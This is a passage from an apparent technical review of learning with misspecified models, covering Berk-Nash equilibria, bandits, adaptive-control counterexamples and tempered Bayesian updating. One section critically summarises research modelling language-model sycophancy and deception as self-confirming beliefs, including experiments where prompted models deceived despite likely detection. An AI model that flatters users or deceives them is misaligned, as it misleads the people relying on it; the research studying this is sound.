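Some Berk-Nash equilibria exist only because the definition lets us choose a convenient belief. Suppose someone bets every day on a fair coin, and his only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Both fit equally well, so we may assume he is certain of 60%, which makes "always bet on heads" an equilibrium. But as we saw in the last section, his belief switches between the two hypotheses forever, and his bets switch with it.

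Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) exclude such cases in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* by showing that an action can be a long-run limit only if it is a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium. Roughly, the action must be optimal under each of the best-fitting hypotheses, where hypotheses that predict the same data for that action count as one. Betting on heads fails because it is a bad bet under the 40% hypothesis. If the action is the only optimal one under every best-fitting hypothesis, the equilibrium is uniformly strict. Then, for any probability below 1, there are starting beliefs from which the learner settles on that action with at least that probability.

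Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, give stability conditions for beliefs. Their local condition, in its simplest form, is that a hypothesis predicts better than every rival whenever the learner is almost certain of it. A learner who then starts close enough to certainty will probably stay close and converge. If some rival predicts better there, the belief moves away. They also give conditions under which a belief converges from any starting point, for example when hypotheses can be eliminated one after another because a better one outpredicts them at every remaining belief.

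### A small misperception that spreads

When the data don't depend on the learner's behaviour, a model with a small KL divergence from the truth at least predicts well. In a closed loop, a population can predict well at every stage and still end up with a belief unrelated to the truth.

*Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies people who receive some private information at the start and then learn only by watching what others do. What people do depends on their tastes as well as their beliefs. If everyone knows how tastes vary in the population, they all learn the truth. But an arbitrarily small misperception of other people's tastes can make everyone certain of one fixed state of the world, whatever the true state is.

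As a simplified example, let a product's quality lie between 0 and 1, and suppose a share x of people buy it when everyone believes its quality is x. Everyone slightly overestimates how keen others are, and expects a share of x + 0.01 to buy. Say the true quality is 0.7 and everyone initially believes this. People then see 70% of others buying. They would expect 71% at a quality of 0.7, so they conclude that the quality is 0.69. Now only 69% buy, so they lower their estimate to 0.68, and so on. After 70 rounds, everyone believes the quality is zero.

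People's predictions were never off by more than one percentage point. The error did so much damage because people's purchases came to reflect only their beliefs, and so gave no new information about the product. A misperception of 0.0001 would lead to the same belief after 7,000 rounds.

The result depends on many possible states being close together. If the quality could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, people who believed 0.5 would expect 51% to buy and see 50%, but 0.5 would still fit best, so their belief would not move. Frick and colleagues likewise find that simplifying what people have to learn makes social learning more robust.

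### Acting on a draw from the belief

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is a popular way to make a learner experiment. In each round, the learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current belief, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. It therefore tries many actions when it is uncertain and mostly repeats the same one when it is confident. The method performs well when the model is correct.

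*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies how a learner behaves when its model is wrong. It starts with a learner who has two hypotheses and chooses between two options, or "arms", with random rewards. The convergence theorems of Frick and colleagues (2023) do not cover this case because they assume conditions that make the belief settle on a single state.

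Suppose the first hypothesis is that the arms have mean rewards of 1 and 0, written (1, 0), and the second is that they have means (0, 1). Rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1. If a hypothesis pair predicts means v and w for an arm whose true mean is g, one reward from that arm changes the log-odds in favour of the first hypothesis by an average of

(v − w) · (2g − v − w) / 2

This drift is g − 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.5 − g for arm 2. Regret here is the expected reward the learner loses per round by not always playing the better arm.

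| True means | Drift when playing arm 1 | Drift when playing arm 2 | Long-run belief | Long-run regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.9) | +0.3 | −0.4 | Certain of one hypothesis, which may be either | 0.1 or 0 |
| (0.3, 0.2) | −0.2 | +0.3 | Fluctuates forever, averaging 0.6 on the first | 0.04 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | +0.3 | +0.3 | Certain of the first | 0 |

When the true mean rewards are 0.8 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, acting on either hypothesis produces evidence for it. A learner who favours the first hypothesis mostly plays arm 1 and receives 0.8 on average, which is much closer to the 1 that hypothesis predicts than to the 0 predicted by the second. It grows more certain of the first hypothesis, stops playing arm 2, and never finds out that arm 2's mean reward is 0.9 instead of 0. Both this outcome and the opposite one, in which the learner settles on the better arm, are strict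 Berk-Nash equilibria.

Which of these happens depends on luck and on the starting belief. The two drifts balance when the belief in the first hypothesis is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. The belief tends to rise when it is above this level and to fall when it is below. An appendix to the paper also gives 57% as the probability of locking into the first hypothesis, which conflicts with the main theorem, where that probability depends on the starting belief. Approximating the log-odds by a continuous process puts the probability of locking into the first hypothesis at about 10% for a learner who starts with 10% belief in it, 41% for one who starts at 50%, and 78% for one who starts at 90%. So the starting belief can permanently affect the outcome. Filter stability guarantees that two learners with different priors will come to agree if they receive the same data, but these learners choose different arms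 and so receive different data.

Once the learner is confident in a hypothesis, it rarely abandons it. For example, a simpler learner might always play the arm it thinks is better and start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. As long as it plays arm 1, each reward raises the log-odds of that hypothesis by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The odds against the hypothesis, raised to the power 0.6, stay constant on average. The probability that these odds ever climb from 1/100 to even is therefore at most (1/100)^0.6, or about 6%. Frick and colleagues use a similar argument to prove local stability.

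Forcing the learner to experiment doesn't help much either. If it plays a random arm in some rounds and the arm it believes is best in the others, a belief in the first hypothesis remains self-confirming unless more than six rounds in seven are random. Up to that point, the evidence from arm 1 outweighs the evidence from arm 2, because neither hypothesis allows for two good arms.

With true means of (0.3, 0.2), each hypothesis refutes itself, as with the monopolist. Both arms disappoint a learner who expects a reward of 1, so playing either one shifts the belief towards the other. Dai and colleagues prove that the belief never converges but has a stable long-run distribution, which doesn't depend on where it started. Let α be the average belief in the first hypothesis, which is also how often the learner plays arm 1. In the long run the average change in the log-odds must be zero, so

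−0.2 · α + 0.3 · (1 − α) = 0

and α = 0.6. The learner plays the worse arm 40% of the time and loses 0.1 each time, which gives the regret of 0.04.

Although the learner's belief averages 0.6, the same kind of approximation suggests that the learner is more than 90% certain of one hypothesis or the other nearly half the time. Other decision rules would change the distribution of beliefs, but the learner must still play arm 1 in 60% of rounds as long as its belief keeps fluctuating in this way.

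With true means of (0.8, 0.2), the first hypothesis fits better on both arms, so the learner becomes certain of it from any starting belief that doesn't exclude it. The hypothesis is false, but it ranks the arms correctly and the regret goes to zero. This is partly luck, because a hypothesis can fit better on every arm and still rank them wrongly. For example, if the hypotheses are (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.5) and the truth is (0.8, 0.9), the first fits better on both arms, but a learner that adopts it will play arm 1 forever and lose 0.1 per round.

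Dai and colleagues apply the same classification to a monopolist who uses Thompson sampling with two hypotheses about the strength of demand. If he underestimates how strongly customers react to price, he may keep switching prices forever. If he overestimates it, he will eventually settle on one price, which may be the wrong one.

They also consider larger sets of hypotheses. For the learner to keep all m hypotheses, some mix of them must cancel every drift. If the drifts are random and symmetric around zero, the probability that such a mix exists is 2^(1−m), or 1/2 for two hypotheses and 1/512 for ten. So with many hypotheses, the learner will usually eliminate most of them. It may then settle on one or keep fluctuating among the few that remain.

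### Sycophancy and deception in language models

Xu and colleagues use this theory to explain why some bad behaviour in language models survives training. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. An agent can either agree with the user or honestly correct him, and then receives approval or disapproval. In the agent's model, agreeing earns approval with probability θ and honesty earns it with probability 1 − θ. Because θ is the only parameter, the model cannot represent a world in which both usually earn approval.

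Let p be the true approval rate for agreeing, q the rate for honesty, and s the share of replies in which the agent agrees. The best-fitting value is

θ = s · p + (1 − s) · (1 − q)

and the agent agrees if θ is above a half. If p is 60% and q is 90%, an agent that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6. It infers that honesty would earn approval only 40% of the time, so it continues to agree. This is the self-confirming pair of arms again. In general, the outcome depends on whether each rate is above 50%:

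| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agreement |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Honesty |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either can persist |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Switches between the two |

An agent that knew both rates would be honest whenever honesty earned more approval than agreement. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, with fluency in place of agreement and accuracy in place of honesty.

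In a model of deception used for experiments, honesty always earns 10, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is detected. Deception is therefore the better choice only if the probability of detection is below 45%. The agent has to learn this probability, but its model allows only values within some range. Suppose the true probability is 80% and the model allows at most 10%. However often the agent is caught, its best-fitting estimate is 10%, so deception appears to earn 80 on average when it actually loses 60. An agent whose model allows only probabilities of 90% or more will always be honest, even if deception is never detected.

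The theorems don't fully support the abstract's description of the observed failures as "structural necessities". Agreement is the only possible outcome exactly when it earns approval more than half the time and honesty earns it less than half the time. In that case, an agent with a perfect model would also agree. When honesty earns more approval than agreement, the restricted model may allow sycophancy to persist or cause the agent to switch between agreement and honesty, but it never makes constant agreement inevitable. For example, if agreement earns approval 60% of the time and honesty 90%, the resulting feedback supports agreement only if the agent agrees in more than 80% of its replies.

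Rationalizability is sometimes too permissive a test for deception. Suppose an agent considers any detection probability from 10% to 60% possible. If it is honest, it learns nothing about detection, so it can remain optimistic, and deception counts as rationalizable. But a Bayesian agent that kept deceiving would learn that detection was likely and stop after a finite number of attempts. Deception is inevitable only for the agent whose range lies entirely below 45%, and that result follows almost directly from the assumed range. Whether trained language models have beliefs restricted in either way is an empirical question.

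Experiments by Xu and colleagues do not settle the question. They tested six models, which they describe as six families although they come from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, each model answered queries containing factual errors, and it received random approval at rates the experimenters set. They tried a ten-by-ten grid of rates, with 50 replies per run and ten runs per setting. The models' weights did not change, so the models could learn only from the last ten outcomes, which the experimenters included in the prompt.

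The results broadly matched the table above. Models were almost always honest when only honesty usually earned approval, and mostly sycophantic when only sycophancy did. When both approval rates were high, the results varied widely between runs, and when both were low, the models switched most often. But some of this has other explanations. An agent with no belief about θ that repeats whatever just earned approval and switches after disapproval would also switch most often when both rates were low.

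In the deception experiment, the system prompt gave each model one of three outlooks on the risk of detection. Models with the overconfident prompt deceived nearly every time, even as detection became certain. Those with the pessimistic prompt hardly ever did, even when detection never happened. Models with the intermediate prompt deceived less as detection became more likely, but many still did so sometimes when deception no longer benefited them. These results show that a prompt can influence a model more than ten recent outcomes do, but not that training gives models similarly fixed beliefs. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and several were the small versions of their product lines, so the results may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026.

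Xu and colleagues recommend designing an agent's beliefs so that no evidence could justify an unsafe action, as with the agent that rules out any detection probability below 90%. If the true probability is 50%, that agent can never learn it, but it still behaves as its designers want. Such fixed beliefs would be harmful if the designers had misjudged which action was safe, because the agent's experience could not correct their mistake.

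## What can a controller guarantee when the real system lies outside its model?

A controller's actions change the state it is estimating, whereas the learners in the last section could influence which data they received but not the coin or the demand curve they were learning about. If the controller's model is wrong about the effect of an action, the real state differs from the state it predicts, and the controller chooses its next action from a worse belief. Even a controller that is optimal for its model can make these errors grow.

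### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The standard controller for a linear system with Gaussian noise is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. A Kalman filter estimates the state, and a regulator multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to choose the action. If the model is right, this combination minimises the average of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort.

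A regulator of this type that measures the state exactly can tolerate an actuator of any strength from half the modeled value upward. In 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that no such margin is guaranteed when the regulator relies on a filter's estimate of the state. Tu (2017) works through the counterexample.

Doyle's system has two state variables, and the controller measures only the first:

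dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m · u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here u is the action, w is process noise with intensity n, v is sensor noise with intensity 1, and m is the actuator's real strength, which the model takes to be 1. If the cost is q · (x₁ + x₂)² + u², the optimal regulator gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the optimal filter gain is g = 2 + √(4 + n). The combined system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1 / (f · g)

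With q = n = 12, both gains are 6, and an actuator 3% stronger than modeled makes the system unstable. An actuator more than about 9% weaker than modeled does too. With q = n = 9,996, both gains are 102, and the actuator only needs to be 0.01% too strong. By contrast, if the regulator with f = 6 could measure both variables exactly, it would keep the system stable for any m above a third.

The filter causes this fragility because it predicts the effect of each action with m = 1. Every action therefore adds an error proportional to (m − 1) · u, and the next action depends on the resulting estimate. Larger actions cause larger errors, so no fixed limit on the filter's error holds whatever the controller does. If there were such a limit, replacing the true state with the estimate could not destabilise a linear system like this one.

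Assuming more process noise, the usual remedy for a diverging Kalman filter, narrows the margin in this example because it raises g. Other kinds of fictitious noise can widen it. Engineers have to test the margin of each LQG design, since optimality does not guarantee one.

### A proof that a learning controller works

If a parameter is unknown, the controller can estimate it while acting. This is called adaptive control. Suppose that the temperature of a chemical reactor differs from its set point by x, and that this deviation grows by itself at an unknown rate θ unless the cooling system, u, counteracts it:

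dx/dt = θ · x + u

The designer wants x to follow a reference model, dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, where r is a command. With θ known, the action u = −(θ + 1) · x + r would achieve this. The adaptive controller uses its estimate θ̂ instead. The tracking error e = x − x_m then obeys

de/dt = −e − (θ̂ − θ) · x

and the controller updates its estimate by the rule

dθ̂/dt = γ · e · x

where γ sets the speed of learning. To show that this works, take a Lyapunov function that combines the two errors:

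V = e² / 2 + (θ̂ − θ)² / (2γ)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −e² − (θ̂ − θ) · x · e + (θ̂ − θ) · x · e = −e²

The designer chose the update rule so that the last two terms cancel. V never increases, so the tracking error never exceeds √(2V(0)), and the parameter error is bounded too. The integral of e² over all time is at most V(0), so e converges to zero as long as the command is bounded. The proof works for any θ and any starting point.

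This argument doesn't show that θ̂ approaches θ, because the parameter error has dropped out of dV/dt. Let θ = 1, γ = 1 and r = 0, and let θ̂ start at zero. The equations become dx/dt = −θ̂ · x and dθ̂/dt = x², so x² + θ̂² stays constant. Since x falls to zero, the final estimate equals the size of the initial deviation. The estimate settles at 0.5 if the reactor starts 0.5 degrees off and at 2 if it starts 2 degrees off, and the temperature returns to its set point in both cases. As with self-confirming beliefs, the wrong estimate lasts because the behaviour it leads to produces no evidence against it.

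### Persistent excitation

The reactor reveals θ only through the product θ · x, which vanishes when x does. Persistent excitation is the condition that inputs keep varying enough for all unknown parameters to be identified. If w is the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, the condition in the form used by Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, is that for some window length T and some δ above zero,

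∫ w(s) · w(s)ᵀ ds ≥ δ · I

over every window from t to t + T, where I is the identity matrix. In other words, each window must contain at least a fixed amount of variation in every direction of parameter space. For the reactor, the integral of x² over each window has to be at least δ, and a constant non-zero command is enough.

A constant command isn't enough to identify two parameters. Suppose a plant's output y settles at twice its input, and the controller sets the input to k_r · r + k_y · y, where r is the command. The output then settles at the command whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. This holds for k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, but also for k_r = 10.5 and k_y = −10, so a constant command can't distinguish between these pairs. A sine wave command can be used instead, because the size and timing of the response provide separate information.

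If the excitation persists and the model is right, the tracking error and the parameter error decay exponentially, and the system can then tolerate some disturbance and model error. A similar requirement applies to newer methods that compute a controller directly from recorded data. Schoellig and colleagues state that their stability guarantees require those data to satisfy a rank condition. An engineer can collect such data in a planned experiment, but an adaptive controller has to learn from whatever happens during operation.

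### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, many adaptive controllers with several parameters had stability proofs. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree (roughly, the number of stages of delay between input and output). In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) examined what happens when this assumption is slightly wrong.

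The controller assumed a first-order plant, 2/(s + 1), with a time constant of one second and an output that settles at twice its input. The real plant also contained a second factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). These neglected dynamics are well damped and about 15 times as fast as the rest, so most engineers would leave them out. The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The matching formulas that Mazouchi gives for a first-order plant yield ideal gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1. The simulations started nearby, at 1.14 and −0.65, where the real system would be stable if the gains stayed fixed.

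According to the first-order model, every k_y below 0.5 is safe, however strong the feedback. A standard stability test on the real plant shows that k_y must also stay above −17.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within 72 seconds |
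| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Slow drift, unstable within 560 seconds |
| 0 | 3, constant | Slow drift, unstable within 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real system delays a signal by half a cycle, so corrections have the wrong sign and reinforce the error. A first-order system never delays a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle, and the cancellation in the Lyapunov proof depends on that limit.

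The slow drift has a different cause. The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the product over time. A sinusoidal disturbance appears in both the error and the signal. If the two sine waves have amplitudes a and c and are in phase, their product is a · c · sin²(ωt), which averages a · c / 2 rather than zero, so the gain keeps moving in one direction. Rohrs and colleagues observed that in the fourth run the output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation while k_y drifted away. With a constant command, k_r can drift along with k_y and keep the average output correct, so the average tracking error does not reveal that k_y is approaching −17.

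A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to cause instability. With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues found drift at every frequency they tried. Filtering the error signal did not help, because it lowered the frequency at which a command could destabilise the system. In another run, the neglected dynamics were less well damped, which brought the limit on k_y to about −4. A disturbance of only 0.1 then caused failure in about the same time as in the fourth run.

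Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the published algorithms should be used only where a backup controller or another safeguard could guarantee stability. In a commentary printed after their paper, Karl Johan Åström disagreed about the cause. He argued that a constant command can identify only one parameter, so a controller that adjusts two will let them drift along a curve. A sinusoidal command can identify both if its frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh the disturbances. His rule was "don't fit a model to bad data", so when the command cannot identify both parameters, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

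Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, likewise treats the counterexample as a failure with a remedy, and describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control. The simulations do not justify rejecting the whole field, since Åström's explanation accounts for the drift and suggests how to prevent it. But the remedy requires excitation, which the original stability proofs did not. Operators often want a constant output, and test signals disturb it. Variation at the wrong frequency can also cause instability, as the first run shows. Rohrs and colleagues accept that excitation helps, but warn that the model error an excited system can tolerate may be extremely small.

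### Bursting

In some systems, drift causes repeated instability rather than permanent failure. The gains drift during a calm period until the system becomes unstable. The resulting oscillations are rich enough to identify the parameters, so the estimates improve and the oscillations die out. Then the drift starts again. Engineers call these episodes bursts.

Tsakalis shows that a wide class of estimators can suffer bursts however small the disturbance. For example, suppose a pump delivers 2 litres per second for each unit of command, and the controller's only information about this gain is that it lies between 1 and 5. While the command is 0.01, the true flow is 0.02, but a disturbance of 0.03 makes the measured flow 0.05. The data fit a gain of 5 perfectly, so the estimator settles on 5. If the command then rises to 10, the controller predicts a flow of 50, but the actual flow is 20. A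 disturbance a thousand times smaller could cause the same error if the command before the rise were also a thousand times smaller.

In general, the worst prediction error is the largest signal times the largest possible parameter error, plus the disturbance. The first term stays the same as the disturbance shrinks to zero. In this worst case, the disturbance matches the command exactly. A real disturbance may rarely do so, but a guarantee against every bounded disturbance has to cover this case.

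A controller's average error can be small even if it has short bursts of large error. If the error is 30 for one second in every 10,000 and zero otherwise, its root mean square is only 0.3. Tsakalis notes that guarantees for modified adaptive controllers typically apply to averages of this kind.

### Four repairs and their costs

Researchers responded to these failures by changing the update rule. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists several robustness modifications after the Rohrs example, including one that keeps the system bounded under any bounded disturbance. The reactor illustrates how the main modifications work. If a disturbance d enters its equation, the rate of change of V becomes −e² + e · d, which can be positive when the error e is small.

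A dead zone turns off learning whenever the error is below a threshold. If |d| never exceeds D and the controller updates only when |e| is above D, V falls whenever the controller is learning, so disturbances cannot make the parameter error grow without limit. The designer must know D. If the threshold is too low, drift can return, and if it is too high, the controller ignores errors it could have corrected. Tsakalis adds that dead zones can suppress bursts when the plant is constant but not when its parameters change. During a calm period, the true parameters can move without producing an error large enough to restart learning.

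Leakage, also called σ-modification, pulls the estimate steadily towards zero or some other default:

dθ̂/dt = γ · (e · x − σ · θ̂)

Leakage keeps both errors bounded under any bounded disturbance, even if the designer doesn't know the disturbance's bound. But when the system is calm, the controller gradually loses what it has learned. Suppose the true θ is 2, so that the reactor is stable only if the estimate is above 1. With σ = 0.01 and no disturbance, the estimate leaks down to 1 and the temperature error oscillates slowly before settling at 0.1 degrees, whereas without leakage it would go to zero.

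Projection keeps the estimate inside a set that the designer believes contains the true value, which bounds the parameters whatever the disturbance. To prevent instability, the designer must also know enough about the neglected dynamics to exclude dangerous gains. In the Rohrs example, keeping k_y between −5 and 0 would stop the slow drift well short of −17. But that alone doesn't prove stability, since in the first run the system became unstable while its gains were still well inside the safe region. Bursts can also continue inside the set, and a larger set allows larger bursts.

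A model's error may also grow with the signals, as it did in Doyle's example, and then no fixed D can bound it. Normalization divides the update by a measure of signal size, such as 1 + x². If the neglected part contributes at most 5% of the signal, its effect on learning then stays limited even when the signal is large. The designer still has to know that this fraction is small enough. The controller also learns more slowly when signals are large, which may be when it most needs to learn. Normalization does not stop drift by itself, so designers combine it with one of the other repairs.

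Even with these modifications, it was hard to say how much model error a given adaptive controller could tolerate. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes finding practically meaningful margins as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection to obtain a guarantee for the same class of plants in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. When the estimate reaches the edge of its permitted set, the controller behaves like a fixed linear one, so linear theory applies. Their result also removes a restriction on the plant's starting state.

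### A recent guarantee of bounded drift

Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) describe a controller that revises a neural-network model while operating, in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*. One of their guarantees is "bounded posterior drift". At each step, the model's parameters change by a learning rate times an update direction. They assume that the direction's length is at most L and that the rate is at most η / (1 + S), where S is the surprise, the negative log-likelihood of the latest observation. If S is never negative, no step is longer than η · L.

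This limits how fast the parameters drift but not how far they can go. If the limit is 0.01 per step, they can still move by 10 in a thousand steps. In the slow Rohrs run with a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, k_y moved by only about 0.03 per second before the system became unstable, so a limit of this kind could have allowed the whole drift.

The assumption about S can also fail. With continuous observations, the likelihood is a density and can exceed 1. In the paper's simulations, each of the two sensor readings has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the model's uncertainty matches that noise, a perfectly predicted pair has a density of about 400 and a surprise of about −6. The cap on the learning rate is then negative, and no positive rate satisfies it. Rescaling the surprise would solve this particular problem.

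Nuchkrua and Boonto also prove input-to-state stability, but they assume that the error in the estimated state stays bounded during adaptation and that the model's errors act as a disturbance of limited size. Doyle's example violates the second assumption. Nuchkrua and Boonto's stability theorem limits only the size of the internal state, and their safety margins rely on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.

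In the simulations, the controller recovered after an abrupt change in the dynamics and stayed within its limits, while a controller with a fixed model had a lasting error. But the test system was stable without any control, before and after the change. It was linear except for one small bounded term, and its command was a sine wave, which helps identify the parameters. The system had no fast dynamics that the model neglected, so the simulations did not include the conditions under which the adaptive controllers of the early 1980s failed.

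## Can a different updating rule limit the harm done by a wrong model?

The results so far mostly concern how much damage a wrong model does under Bayes' rule or an approximation to it. Another approach is to change the rule. Adding process noise keeps a filter's gain up, coarsening the posterior caps the weight of the data, and exponential forgetting discounts old observations. Each change limits one kind of harm under its own assumptions, and most reduce accuracy or confidence when the model is right.

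### Raising the likelihood to a power

Berk's theorem says that under certain conditions a learner with a wrong model ends up believing the best-fitting hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows by simulation that these conditions can fail in an ordinary regression. In the simulation, a learner predicts y from x using polynomials. Model M₀ contains only flat lines, M₁ straight lines, and so on up to M₅₀, and every model assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. In reality, each point depends on a coin toss. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0).

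The best-fitting hypothesis is the flat line y = 0 with half the variance of the noisy points. It also gives the best predictions in squared error, and M₀ starts with substantial prior weight. As data accumulated, the belief still moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the flat line and ought to help. With 100 data points, about 50 of them at (0, 0), the belief's average curve followed the noise and predicted badly. Bayes' rule did very well when the data contained only the noisy points, for which the model is correct.

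The cause is an effect already seen with the coin, where an average of wrong hypotheses predicted better than either one alone. Suppose the noisy points have variance 1, and imagine a collection of wiggly curves that all pass through the origin, each with an assumed noise of 0.3. Away from the origin, the curves scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.95. Their average is then a narrow forecast at x = 0 and a wide one elsewhere, which is roughly how the data behave and which no single hypothesis in the model can express. The average log loss per point is:

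| Forecast | Log loss |
|---|---|
| The flat line | 1.07 |
| One of the wiggly curves | 5.02 |
| The average of the wiggly curves | 0.57 |

Bayes' rule weights each model by how well its averaged forecasts predicted the data, so M₅₀ can get more weight than M₀ even though nearly every curve in it predicts very poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. A small model loses this advantage once its few coefficients are well determined, which would explain why the weight keeps moving to larger models. In a related experiment with a single large model, the belief eventually settled on the flat line, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

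Their remedy is tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

new belief ∝ prior · likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. To see why a lower power helps, take the fair coin again, with the hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3, the worse hypothesis, by 0.5, and a tail multiplies them by 1.75. The typical odds shrink, but the average factor is (0.5 + 1.75) / 2 = 1.125, so the average odds grow to about 130,000 after 100 flips. Rare lucky runs produce almost all of that average. With one rival hypothesis they hardly matter, but with thousands of rivals, some rival may be having a lucky run at any time. Under tempering, the average factor is

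(0.5^η + 1.75^η) / 2

which is below 1 for any η below about 0.34. The average odds then shrink too. If the same holds for every rival, their combined odds against the best hypothesis cannot grow on average, however many there are. When the model is right, the average factor at η = 1 is exactly 1, so Bayes' rule needs no such correction. Wu and Martin give an equivalent explanation: with a small enough η, the tempered belief is the ordinary Bayesian belief for a different model, one that does contain the truth.

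The right power depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald developed an algorithm called SafeBayes to choose it from the data. For each candidate power η, the algorithm computes the tempered belief before each observation from the earlier ones, then records the log loss of the individual hypotheses, averaged under that belief. It picks the η with the smallest total. Bayes' rule would instead score the averaged forecast. In the table above, the wiggly curves would have a loss of 5.02 under SafeBayes rather than 0.57, which is worse than the flat line's loss.

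In the experiment with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was right, it did almost as well as Bayes' rule and sometimes better. Learning η by Bayes' rule as one more unknown did not work, because the belief still fit the data far too closely. Standard criteria for choosing a model, including AIC, BIC and cross-validation, also had serious problems. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause such failures. They also note that someone who cares only about log loss has no reason to temper, because hypercompression improves log loss.

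SafeBayes does not in general make the belief as wide as it should be. For example, the learner who estimates a mean might assume that readings have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. A power of η = 1/4 would make the 95% interval correct. But with a flat prior, changing η changes only the width of the belief, and a wider belief has a higher average loss, so SafeBayes would keep η = 1. The interval would then contain the true mean only 67% of the time. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the power. The method that performed best on coverage was designed for that purpose. It resamples the data and adjusts η until the intervals contain the best-fitting value as often as they should. In some of their examples, the model was too wrong for any power to fix.

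### Mixing the old belief with the new one

With a fixed η and only a few hypotheses, tempering does not change where a belief ends up. It multiplies every change in the log-odds by η, so the coin learner still becomes certain of 0.6, only more slowly. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a rule that does change the destination:

new belief = (1 − γ) · old belief + γ · Bayesian update

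The weight γ must shrink as observations accumulate, fast enough for the sum of γ² to be finite but slowly enough for the sum of γ to be infinite, as with γ = 1/n at the nth observation. The learner's forecasts then provably converge to the best mixture of its hypotheses, meaning the weighted average with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The theorem holds when observations are independent, there are finitely many outcomes and hypotheses, and no hypothesis rules out a possible outcome.

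For the fair coin, the best mixture puts 2/3 on 0.6 and 1/3 on 0.3, which gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. If the learner currently has 90% on 0.6, Bayes' rule would move this to 94.7% after a head and 83.7% after a tail, which average 89.2%. A learner that takes many small steps follows this average, so its weight on 0.6 drifts down towards 2/3. With full steps, the log-odds of 0.6 rise by an average of 0.067 per flip, and the learner ends up certain of 0.6.

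The conservative rule beats Bayes' rule in log loss whenever some mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than every single hypothesis. In one example, an observation has three equally likely outcomes, and each of three hypotheses gives a different outcome a probability of 1/5 and the other two 2/5. A Bayesian learner keeps switching between the hypotheses, while the conservative learner settles on equal weights and predicts the true probabilities. But if a coin is fair and the two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.8, no mixture is closer to the truth than 0.6, so both learners settle on 0.6.

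If the model is right, the conservative learner also finds the truth, but it can take a very long time. Suppose the coin really lands heads 60% of the time and the learner starts with equal weights on 0.3 and 0.6. Treating the small steps as a smooth flow, I get a weight of about 18% on the false hypothesis after a million flips with γ = 1/n. A Bayesian learner would typically give it a weight of less than one in ten million after only 100 flips. Larger steps speed up the conservative learner considerably. With γ = n^(−0.6), which also satisfies the conditions, the weight on the false hypothesis after a million flips is about 0.4%.

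Conservative updating is designed to find averaged forecasts that beat each of the forecasts being averaged, while SafeBayes does not count that improvement. The choice of method depends on how the belief will be used. A weight of 2/3 on "0.6" gives a perfect forecast of the next flip, but it is meaningless as the probability that "0.6" is true, since both hypotheses are false.

### Limiting the influence of one observation

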